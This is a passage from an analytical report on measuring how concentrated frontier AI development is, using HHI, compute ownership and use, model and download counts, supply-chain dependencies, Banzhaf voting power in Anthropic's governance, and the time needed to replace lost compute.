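All five estimates could be wrong at once. If each can fall anywhere in its interval, the HHI ranges from about 2,060 for the most even combination to about 2,810 for the most uneven, or from 4.9 to 3.6 effective developers. Both extremes are very unlikely, since each requires several errors to coincide. Even this range is small compared with the effect of changing the boundary or the definition of an actor. Better estimates of DeepMind's compute would help to show who was ahead in December 2025, but would do little to settle whether AI development is concentrated.

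### Matching the index to the question

The indices answer different questions, so an analyst should choose one before seeing which gives the most striking result.

| Question | Suitable index | Result for the five, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many developers could carry on if the others stopped? | Number of actors above a stated size | 5 |
| Is one developer pulling away? | Largest share and its lead over the next | 28.4%, 2.6 points ahead |
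| Has the field become more concentrated, or would a merger make it so? | HHI or its effective number | 2,219, or 4.5 |
| Are there many small groups as well as a few large ones? | Effective number from entropy | 4.7 |
| How unequal are the members of a fixed group, such as the world's countries? | Gini coefficient | 0.19 |
| How few developers would have to agree, or be coerced? | Smallest coalition above a threshold taken from the question | 2 for a majority |

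The effective number is the best single measure for most arguments about how many frontier developers there are. It uses all the shares, mergers can only lower it, and its units are easy to understand. It is best reported with the largest share, because an effective number of four could mean four equal developers or one with nearly half of the total and many small ones. The Gini coefficient is the easiest measure to misuse. It suits a fixed population, such as all the world's countries, where those with no compute belong in the count and nobody can change the result by leaving them out.

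## Choosing what to count, and why published measurements disagree

Published measurements of AI concentration mostly use the same few indices, so when they disagree, the cause is usually what the analyst counted. Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the frontier models in one count for 2025, and Chinese models accounted for 66 per cent of the activity on one platform in July 2026. All of these figures could be accurate, but if someone quotes only one to show that China is far behind or far ahead, the conclusion mostly reflects which quantity they chose.

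### Compute owned

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so researchers have to infer who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It had earlier estimated the same five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60 per cent. The rise is similar in the two estimates, so it is better established than the share itself.

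Epoch AI estimates the total number of chips sold from chip makers' revenue and prices, then divides them among the buyers. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide because Nvidia tells investors only that its largest customers together provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimated that Microsoft provided about 21 per cent of that revenue in 2024, Meta 11 per cent, and Amazon and Google 8 per cent each. Epoch AI checked these shares against the buyers' reported investment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 per cent.

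Revenue shares also understate how many chips the largest buyers get, because they pay less for each one. If these buyers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at a half and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, that is 3 to 6 per cent more.

The HHI for ownership lies somewhere between 1,150 and 1,600, which is lower than one might expect when five companies hold 71 per cent. Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta between 11 and 12 per cent, which leaves about 35 per cent for the other three. If those three had equal shares, the five together would contribute about 1,150 points. If their shares were as uneven as possible without any of them overtaking Google, the five would contribute about 1,470. Everyone else could add perhaps 125, since the next-largest owner, probably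 the cloud company CoreWeave, had only about 4 per cent.

These figures show who owns chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. It also doesn't track where the chips are, and American companies often build data centres abroad.

The figure for China is also incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13 per cent. Chinese companies also reportedly rent American chips in other countries, which a count of owners would not show.

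### Compute used

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for other things. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of ownership at the end of 2025 with the estimates of use given earlier, in H100-equivalents. The ownership column includes chips that were not yet running.

| Company | Owned | Used for frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
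| Google | 4,980,000 | 1,583,000 (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 2,310,000 | 996,000 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | About 550,000 | 615,000 |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1,743,000 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1,190,000 |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

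The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so it isn't a neutral source. The memo's figure would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Applying the spending ratio to OpenAI's compute would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the discrepancy. This seems plausible because Anthropic uses many chips that Amazon and Google designed.

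The DeepMind figure comes from a chain of estimates. Epoch AI assumes that 69 per cent of Google's chips were installed and running, and that Google's cloud business used half of those. It credits DeepMind with 35 per cent of the cloud half, where business customers use Google's Gemini models, and 57 per cent of the rest:

4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million

Google disclosed the equal split between cloud and other uses, but Epoch AI says that estimating DeepMind's share of each half took significant guesswork. It also describes its split of Meta's compute, between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, as "vibe-sy".

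Use can change while ownership stays the same. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If that transfer had happened by December 2025, the HHI for the five developers would have been about 2,360 instead of 2,219, but the ownership column would not have changed. Ownership is the better measure of who could refuse to rent out chips, while use is the better measure of who can train a frontier model now.

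### Models released, by developer and by country

Counting models makes development look much less concentrated than counting compute does. Akimitsu's index by developer, based on Epoch AI's database, was about 490 in 2025, the value that about 20 developers with equal shares would give. The index by country was 5,539 in 2026. Akimitsu concludes that firms still compete with one another, while competition between countries is mainly between two states.

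The contrast is real, but comparing those two numbers exaggerates it. The 2026 figure is fragile, because it rests on the 23 models mentioned earlier. A split of 16, 6 and 1 gives exactly 5,539, and if two of the 16 had come from the second country, the index would have been 4,934. The last full year is more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in 2025 and American ones released 68:

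10,000 × [(79/164)² + (68/164)²] ≈ 4,040

The other 17 models could add at most 107 points, if they all came from one country. The 2025 index by country is therefore between 4,040 and 4,150, about eight times the index by developer. Using the 2026 figure makes it look eleven times as high.

An index near 4,000 can also occur without one country dominating, since two equal countries with no others would score 5,000. Akimitsu's figure for 2023 is 2,977, which is possible only if the two leading countries had no more than 77 per cent of the models between them. In 2025 they had 90 per cent. The index rose largely because the other countries' combined share shrank, and China and the United States ended up with fairly similar shares.

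A count that treats every release equally probably doesn't measure the frontier. A total of 164 models in a year is more than three a week, and few of them can have been close to the best available. Such a count also ignores scale. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much computing as training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but each would add one to its country's total. A developer that publishes several small models can outscore one that spends the year on a single large one, and a model kept for internal use isn't counted.

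Weighting each model by its training compute would fix part of this. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* does this with Epoch AI's database of notable models, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute. But this method has the opposite bias. If GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were the only two models, the United States would have 99 per cent of the compute, and DeepSeek would get no credit for needing far less. Epoch AI also has only limited figures for the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025, so a weighted count has to rely on guesses for many of the models that matter most.

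A better count for most purposes would include only each developer's best model on a given date, and only if it is within a stated distance of the leading model. This count would cover far fewer models, so one release could change the result substantially, but it would include only advanced models.

### Usage and sales

Counting usage instead of releases measures what customers choose rather than what developers offer. Akimitsu takes usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19 per cent of usage, no other provider had reached 16 per cent, and the HHI was 1,149. Grouping the same data by country gives a much higher HHI of about 5,445, because Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of usage and American developers 33 per cent.

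OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using its figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because its range of users and models is limited and the figures favour models that developers can't easily access elsewhere. Businesses with an OpenAI contract and people who use ChatGPT directly have little need for OpenRouter. Menlo Ventures' estimate for business customers at the end of 2025, given earlier (40, 27 and 21 per cent for the three largest suppliers), implies an HHI of at least 2,770. Epoch AI agrees with Menlo's ranking but treats the shares with caution.

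The result also depends on whether "usage" means the amount of text processed or the money paid for it. Du found prices from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. Suppose one provider processes 90 per cent of all tokens at $0.10 per million and its only competitor processes 10 per cent at $15 per million. The competitor earns 94 per cent of the revenue. The HHI is high either way, about 8,200 by tokens and 8,900 by revenue, but a different company dominates in each case.

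Du follows the market for inference, meaning the paid use of models, over three years.

| Quarter | HHI |
| --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2023 | 4,558 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 3,215 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2,290 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 |

The index fell mainly because OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. That drop alone took about 3,070 points off the index, but the other companies' growth added about 600, so the total fall was 2,472. Du had no data on transaction volumes and estimated market shares from proxies, so these shares could be wrong, and an error in OpenAI's would change the index a lot, especially in 2023. The downward trend is still believable, because OpenAI had few serious competitors when the series began and several by the end.

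### The antitrust thresholds

Du calls the latest value, 2,086, "moderately concentrated" and argues that the falling index makes antitrust action less urgent. That label depends on the threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market, which US antitrust agencies adopted in 2010. The agencies had set the threshold at 1,800 in 1982, and they returned to that figure in 2023, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains. By the current threshold, 2,086 is highly concentrated. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal guide, reports that the 2023 guidelines still shape how the agencies review mergers.

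Under the current threshold, every value in Du's series indicates a highly concentrated market. The market has become less concentrated but has not moved into a lower category, so Du's argument about urgency loses much of its support.

The agencies wrote these thresholds to judge mergers. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30 per cent of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. On Du's figures, if OpenAI bought a competitor with 1.5 per cent of the market, the index would rise by 2 × 34 × 1.5 = 102 points, and the agencies would presume the deal illegal on both grounds.

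A single merger can push a market over the threshold. Akimitsu reports an HHI of 1,410 for cloud computing, where the three largest companies together hold 63 per cent of the market. If two of them merged, each with the average share of 21 per cent, the index would rise by 882 points to about 2,290.

No agency has set an equivalent line for shares of compute, model releases or downloads. Competitors in an antitrust market sell products that customers can substitute for one another, and regulators worry that a merged company will raise prices or offer less. An HHI of 1,410 may be tolerable by that standard. It could still alarm someone who worries that three companies could agree to deny compute to everyone else, or reassure someone who wants few enough companies to negotiate a safety agreement.

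### Downloads of open-weight models

Longpre and colleagues consider downloads the most reliable measure of how widely people adopt open-weight models. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted no more than one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Old models still looked too popular because automated software keeps downloading them without really using them, so for most comparisons the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

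Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online communities adapted open image generators, and by 2025 developers outside the top 20 accounted for more than half. Downloads therefore became much less concentrated among developers while five companies were acquiring a larger share of the world's AI compute.

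The ranking depends on who is credited with each model. Among models released in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community ranked first with 16.4 per cent of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6 per cent. But it mainly repackages other developers' models so that they run on personal computers. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit the developer of the original model instead, which is better for assessing the risk that a flaw spreads from a base model to its descendants. Crediting the repackager makes more sense for studying who distributes models, which matters because a malicious or careless repackager could alter thousands of copies.

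Measuring downloads by country is harder still, because 34 per cent went to models by people with no stated affiliation and 24 per cent to models by international or online groups. China had 17.1 per cent and the United States 15.8 per cent. The HHI calculated from the published shares depends on how the two categories without a country are treated. It is about 570 if they are included in the total but their shares aren't squared, about 2,280 if each is treated as a country, and about 3,160 if both are dropped from the total. The lowest figure is the most defensible for the whole platform, because thousands of unconnected hobbyists shouldn't be counted as one actor.

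Downloads are also a loose measure of use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people counts the same as a student who tries it and deletes it. Closed models don't appear in the data, so the figures can't show whether customers are moving between open and closed models.

### Inputs to AI chips

The highest published indices are for the materials and equipment used to make AI chips. Akimitsu puts these on the same scale as models and cloud services.

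| Market or production step | Units | Largest share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud services | Firms | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Firms | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| The most advanced lithography | Firms | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
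| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Packaging joins memory and processors into a working AI chip, and lithography machines print the circuits. Some of these indices reflect little more than the largest share. For packaging, the index of 8,100 is 90 squared, because Akimitsu doesn't square the shares of unlisted firms. This omission hardly matters here, since the remaining 10 per cent could add at most 100 points.

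The figure for cloud services has a larger weakness. Akimitsu labels it a proxy for installed computing capacity, but it uses revenue from all cloud computing, and many customers rent ordinary servers for websites and databases. The AI part of the market may well be divided differently. For example, OpenAI rents a lot of compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, neither of which is among the three largest cloud companies.

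Akimitsu's main conclusion is that concentration rises steadily from models and cloud services towards raw materials. This holds for the rows that count firms, but much of the apparent difference between models and minerals comes from counting firms for models and countries for minerals. Grouping models by country would raise their index too. In 2025 the index by country for model releases was about 4,100, higher than the figure for copper refining (2,584) and not far below the one for rare-earth mining (5,054).

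The result also depends on which stage of production is measured. For cobalt, the index by country is 2,815 for reserves in the ground, 5,562 for mining and 6,241 for refining. The leading country also changes, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo has half the reserves and mines 73 per cent of the cobalt, while China has about 1 per cent of the reserves but refines 79 per cent. Someone who looked only at mining would see that AI's cobalt supply depends on the Congo, but not that it also depends on China.

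### Capability gaps

Shares don't show how far ahead the best models are. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale. From January 2026 to the end of May, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap is the four-month lag mentioned earlier, and it had widened slightly since October 2025.

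Points and months can give different impressions of the same gap. These figures imply that closed models gained about 2 points a month. If progress became twice as fast and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall to two months, so open models would be catching up when measured in months, even though they were no closer in ability when measured in points.

The gap also reflects only the best model in each group, so it would be four months whether ten developers published open models of that standard or only one did. With only one, the gap could widen quickly if that developer stopped publishing. The comparison also excludes models that companies have not released publicly, which included Mythos for almost three months, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is probably longer than four months.

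### Tracing each disagreement to a choice

The figures for China show how much the choice of quantity alone can change the result. The revenue comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and the other rows come from the measurements above.

| Quantity | Date | Chinese share or amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI compute owned | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total |
| Frontier models released | 2025 | 48% (United States 41%) |
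| Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 66% (United States 33%) |
| Hugging Face downloads of new models | Year to August 2025 | 17% (United States 16%) |
| AI revenue | October 2026 | Six leading firms earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total |

These measurements are more consistent than they first appear. Many of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so an American company can run a Chinese model on American chips and charge its own customers for it. The usage then counts as Chinese and the compute as American, and the developer may earn nothing. This makes China look strong in measures of model use and weak in measures of hardware and revenue. Compute and revenue are much more relevant than downloads to the question of who could afford the next generation of training runs.

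Economists have had similar trouble measuring concentration in whole economies. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. The table below lists the disagreements in this section and the choices that led to them.

| Figures that seem to disagree | Choice that explains it | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
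| Five companies own 71% of AI compute, but five developers probably use less than half | Quantity | Ownership or use. Only Google and Meta are on both lists |
| Google owned about a quarter of AI compute, but DeepMind used about a tenth | Quantity and level | A whole company's chips or those its laboratory uses |
| An HHI for model releases in 2025 of 490 or about 4,100 | Level | Developers or countries |
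| An HHI for releases by country of about 4,100 or 5,539 | Date | All of 2025 or 23 models from part of 2026 |
| An HHI for usage of 1,149 or at least 2,770 | Boundary, and also date | OpenRouter in July 2026 or business customers at the end of 2025 |
| An HHI for downloads by country of 570, 2,280 or 3,160 | Level and boundary | Whether people and groups without a country count as actors, or count at all |
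| An HHI of 1,149 for model usage but 9,804 for gallium | Quantity and level | Usage by firm or production by country |
| China has 5% of compute but 48% of model releases | Quantity | Chips owned or models released |
| An inference market at 2,086 is "moderately" or "highly" concentrated | None of the four | The 2010 threshold or the 2023 one |

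## Measuring who can stop or redirect development

A company with a tiny share of an industry can sometimes halt all of it. Suppose an AI developer buys chips in equal amounts from five makers, and every chip needs a cheap part that only one other company can make. The part accounts for 1 per cent of the developer's spending. If one chip maker stops selling, the developer loses a fifth of its chips. If the maker of the part stops selling, the developer gets no working chips at all, because

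working chips = min(chips, parts)

and the scarcer input sets the limit, whatever it costs. ASML is in roughly this position, since nobody else makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Shares can also exaggerate power. In 2018 the economist Carl Shapiro warned against treating rising concentration as proof that competition has weakened, since an industry also becomes more concentrated when efficient firms win customers from inefficient ones. In 2019 Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton objected more generally that a link between concentration and high prices doesn't show that one caused the other, because costs, demand and barriers to entry affect both. In AI, a developer's large share of compute might mean that nobody can challenge it, or only that investors currently prefer it.

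An analyst can look for power more directly by mapping who depends on whom, calculating who can change the outcome of a vote, or recording who has the authority to make each decision.

### Dependency networks

A dependency network represents organisations as points and draws an arrow from each supplier to its customers. An analyst can build and use one in five steps:

1. Choose the organisations and collect documents that describe their dealings.
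2. Record the type and direction of each tie, and merge duplicate names.
3. Keep only the ties that bear on the question, such as supply ties for a question about who could cut off compute.
4. Calculate a measure of each organisation's position, then check whether another measure changes the ranking.
5. For the highest-ranked suppliers, find out what their customers would do without them.

Cen and colleagues carried out the first four steps to build their network of AI organisations. A language model read each public document twice and listed the ties it described. The researchers then checked 50 ties by hand. They confirmed every detail of 45, found one wrong detail in another, and couldn't check the sources for the remaining four. Their rankings leave out organisations that appear fewer than three times.

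They used five measures of position:

- Degree is the number of ties an organisation has.
- Betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others.
- PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, is high if arrows reach an organisation from others with high scores.
- Two-hop descendants are an organisation's direct recipients and those they supply or fund in turn.
- SpringRank treats each arrow as a spring that tries to hold the supplier one level above its customer. It finds the levels, s, that strain the springs least, by minimising the sum of (s of supplier − s of customer − 1)² over all ties. In a simple chain from chip maker to cloud company to developer, the levels would be 2, 1 and 0.

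| Measure | Leader | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree | Google (1,345) | Nvidia (1,163) |
| Betweenness | Google (0.163) | Nvidia (0.120) |
| PageRank | OpenAI (0.051) | Nvidia (0.044) |
| Two-hop descendants | Nvidia (1,817) | Google (1,773) |
| SpringRank, supply ties only | TSMC (1.60) | Groq (1.41) |

Some of these leads are very small. When Cen and colleagues kept only supply ties, Google had 1,019 two-hop descendants, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017, so a few more press releases could have put any of the three first.

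OpenAI's lead on PageRank may partly reflect its dependence on other companies rather than its power. The arrows run from suppliers and investors to the organisations that receive their goods or money, and standard PageRank gives higher scores to the organisations the arrows point to. OpenAI could therefore score highly because well-connected companies supply and fund it.

SpringRank is better at finding suppliers near the start of the chain. TSMC, which manufactures the chips that Nvidia and others design, ranks first. But the top six also include GMI Cloud, a small compute rental company that most developers could probably replace much more easily than TSMC. The United States, which appears in supply ties mainly as a buyer, has the lowest score, −0.79. Yet the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 with a single letter, using legal authority that a ranking based on supply leaves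 out.

Cen and colleagues started their search from 36 model providers, so coverage is thinner further upstream from those companies. ASML isn't among the top six on SpringRank or the top 15 by degree. One of the ASML ties they describe in detail is its stake of about 11 per cent in the French developer Mistral, which matters far less to AI development than ASML's machines do. The search also covered only English-language results, as seen from San Francisco, and four fifths of the ties appear in just one document.

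The network also counts ties without weighting them by importance, so a minor marketing partnership can count as much as the supply of every chip a company uses. This probably explains why the HHI for compute and hardware is only 540 in this data, the same as if about 18 organisations had equal shares. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting ties by something like revenue would give a higher figure.

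They also looked for chokepoints by sorting organisations into groups that deal mostly with one another, then counting each organisation's connections outside its own group. In compute and hardware, Nvidia had the most, with 165, and AMD came second with 48. Many separate groups therefore deal with Nvidia, but the count doesn't measure how many of them could manage with AMD's chips instead. The fifth step is to find that out, which requires contracts and technical evidence about each supplier.

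### Voting power

An analyst can calculate power exactly when people decide by voting. The lawyer John Banzhaf published the best-known method in 1965, in an attack on the voting system of Nassau County in New York. The six members of the county's board had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, but a member with 31 votes could reach only 56 with the support of all three smaller members. So the three smaller members could never change a result, even though they had 25 of the 115 votes.

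The Banzhaf index takes four steps to calculate:

1. List the voters, their votes and the number of votes needed to win.
2. List every coalition with enough votes to win.
3. In each one, mark the voters whose departure would make it lose. These voters are critical.
4. Divide the number of times each voter is critical, c, by the total for all voters:

Banzhaf index of voter i = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

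Suppose A has 50.1 per cent of a company's votes, B has 30 per cent and C has 19.9 per cent. The winning coalitions are A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three. Each would lose the vote without A but still win without B or C, so A is critical four times and the others never. A's index is therefore 4/4, or 100 per cent.

If A sells 0.2 per cent of the votes to C, any two of the three can win. Each voter is critical in two coalitions, so each voter's index is 2/6.

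| Votes of A, B and C | HHI of the votes | Banzhaf index of A, B and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50.1%, 30%, 19.9% | 3,806 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 49.9%, 30%, 20.1% | 3,794 | 33.3% each |

The HHI barely changes, although A has gone from total control to having no more power than C.

The index requires a voting rule, so it is unsuitable for the five developers' shares of compute. It also treats every coalition as equally likely, which ignores whether some voters tend to agree. At the end of 2023, according to Common Wealth, the two founders of Google held 51.5 per cent of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through a class of shares that made up 7 per cent of all shares. If the founders always voted together, they had all the voting power. But neither had a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the result would have depended on other shareholders.

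### Anthropic's two sources of control

Anthropic's founders are in almost exactly the same position as A in the first example. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally and is held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders. On those matters, the founders' company has a Banzhaf index of 100 per cent and the public shareholders have zero. Amazon and Google also have zero, despite owning more than a quarter of Anthropic between them, because their shares generally carry no votes.

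This control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more shares can't dilute the 50.1 per cent, and that each founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say over it. The founders lose the special share only when fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days.

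Most of the founders also have to agree on how to vote. If they don't, the special share's votes follow the split among public shareholders, who would then decide the result. Seven founders who all vote yes or no will always produce a majority, but if one left, the remaining six could split three against three. Shareholders whose index is normally zero would then have all the power.

A separate trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors through its own special share. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as independent, with five members who have no financial interest in the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding this power to the founders' 50.1 per cent, because the two apply to different votes. The trust has an index of 100 per cent in electing most directors, as does the founders'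 company in electing the rest.

An empty board seat can matter more than either special share. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes a board of seven seats before the stock-market listing. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one had been vacant since May. With a full board, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three, and each director would have an index of one seventh. With six directors, votes could be tied, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest. This gave him an index of one third and each of the others about 13 per cent. If the directors had split three to three according to who elected them, the trust's side would have lost.

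Directors needn't vote with whoever elected them, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's board had split according to who elected each director. The trust's power also has limits that outsiders can't fully check. In October, loops pointed out that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a class of shares that carries votes only on certain matters.

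None of these calculations identifies who decides to start a training run. Managers make such decisions under the board's supervision. Shareholders don't vote on individual models. According to Popular AI's account of the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

### Scoring formal authority

Political scientists have measured a similar kind of authority in governments. The Regional Authority Index, by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues, scores regional governments on ten dimensions, including taxation, borrowing and influence over national laws. Each score corresponds to a rule that someone can look up. For borrowing, a region scores 0 if it can't borrow, 1 if it needs the central government's permission in advance, 2 if it can borrow without permission but within limits, and 3 if the central government imposes no restrictions. The ten scores add up to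 a maximum of 30.

A version for AI could work like this:

1. List the decisions that matter. Five good candidates are starting a training run, halting one, releasing a model, seeing inside the project and cutting off its compute.
2. Score each actor's formal power over each decision. Give 3 for deciding in ordinary circumstances, 2 for being able to block or force the decision in some circumstances, 1 for a right to be told or consulted, and 0 for no formal role.
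3. Record the law, charter or contract that supports each score, and write "unknown" where it is secret.
4. Note what happened the last time somebody used the power.

The table applies the scale to Anthropic in late 2026. The scores are rough judgements from public evidence, and contracts or legal advice that outsiders haven't seen could change several of them.

| Decision | Board and managers | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Compute suppliers | US government |
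| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a training run | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt a training run | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| Release or transfer a model | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| See inside the project | 3 | Unknown | Unknown | 0 |
| Cut off compute | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

The trust gets 1 for releasing or transferring a model because, before the listing, Anthropic had to notify it before certain transfers of capable models. The government gets 2 because of the June export order. Its scores for halting a run and cutting off compute are ranges because the reach of the Defense Production Act is disputed. It gets 0 for seeing inside because the published arrangements for testing models are voluntary. The suppliers get 2, assuming they can suspend service for a serious breach of contract, as cloud companies usually can. Suspending service would also halt training, but this power is counted only once in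 the sheet. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators. They would need their own column and would score above 0 only for seeing inside.

Counting the actors with at least 2 in each row is more useful than adding up each column. The column totals would be 15 for the board and managers and 2 or slightly more for the suppliers, which is misleading because the suppliers' one power might be enough to stop everything. Only Anthropic can start a training run, while its suppliers and perhaps the government could stop one. The power to choose a direction can therefore be highly centralised even when the power to stop is spread among several organisations.

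Formal authority can also fail when somebody uses it. OpenAI's board would have scored 3 for choosing the chief executive in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how he returned after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and how most of the directors who had removed him then left. An analyst should keep the formal score and record this outcome beside it. Anthropic, by contrast, followed the government's order and switched its models off the same day.

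### Renting compute from competitors

Google, Amazon and SpaceX rent compute to Anthropic while building AI of their own. We can measure such a supplier's power with the Banzhaf index by treating a training run as a motion that passes only when the laboratory and enough suppliers take part. With one supplier, the laboratory and the supplier are both essential, so each has an index of 50 per cent. Extra suppliers help the laboratory only if they give it access to more capacity than it needs.

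| Suppliers | Number needed for the run | Laboratory's index | Index of each supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | Any 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | Any 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | All 3 | 25% | 25% |

A laboratory that needs all three of its suppliers is in a weaker position than one with a single supplier, because any of the three can stop its training run. Anthropic has several suppliers, but if it uses almost all the compute it can get, it may be closer to needing all of them than to being able to manage without one.

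A competitor has more reason to cut off a laboratory than a neutral supplier does, but doing so would be expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion for Anthropic's compute commitments presumably includes other kinds of contract. Any supplier that stopped serving Anthropic would put its part of this income at risk, and Google and Amazon would also reduce the value of their shares in Anthropic.

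Google's latest investment may have slightly reduced its leverage over Anthropic. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of shares around the time of the listing, which cut the further financing Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. That financing came with conditions, so Google gave up some of its ability to withhold money later. Broadcom, which doesn't sell a competing frontier model, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. If the two companies fell out, Anthropic could probably find another lender or shareholder more quickly than another equipment supplier.

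### How long a replacement would take

A supplier's power to halt development lasts only until the developer finds a replacement. The time this takes depends on how much compute the developer loses, how much it can rent immediately and how quickly it can add the rest:

replacement time = (compute lost − compute rented immediately) / compute added per month

Suppose Anthropic had lost half its compute at the end of 2025, or about 595,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100-equivalents during that year, an average of about 113,000 a month. If Anthropic had added compute at that pace, it would have needed just over five months to replace what it lost. Anthropic later agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. If it could have done so immediately after the loss, it would have needed about two and a half months. Both figures are optimistic, because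 Anthropic would have needed this compute on top of the growth it had already planned, and its engineers might have had to adapt its software to different chips.

Whether five months is a long time depends on how fast other developers are moving. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind the closed frontier, so they would overtake a leading developer that made no progress for five months. A developer that lost half its compute would slow down but not stop, so it would probably keep some of its lead over open models while falling behind its closed competitors.

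A similar calculation shows how long a competitor would need to catch up with the leader, if both keep growing at steady rates:

catch-up time in years = ln(leader's compute / rival's compute) / ln(rival's annual growth / leader's annual growth)

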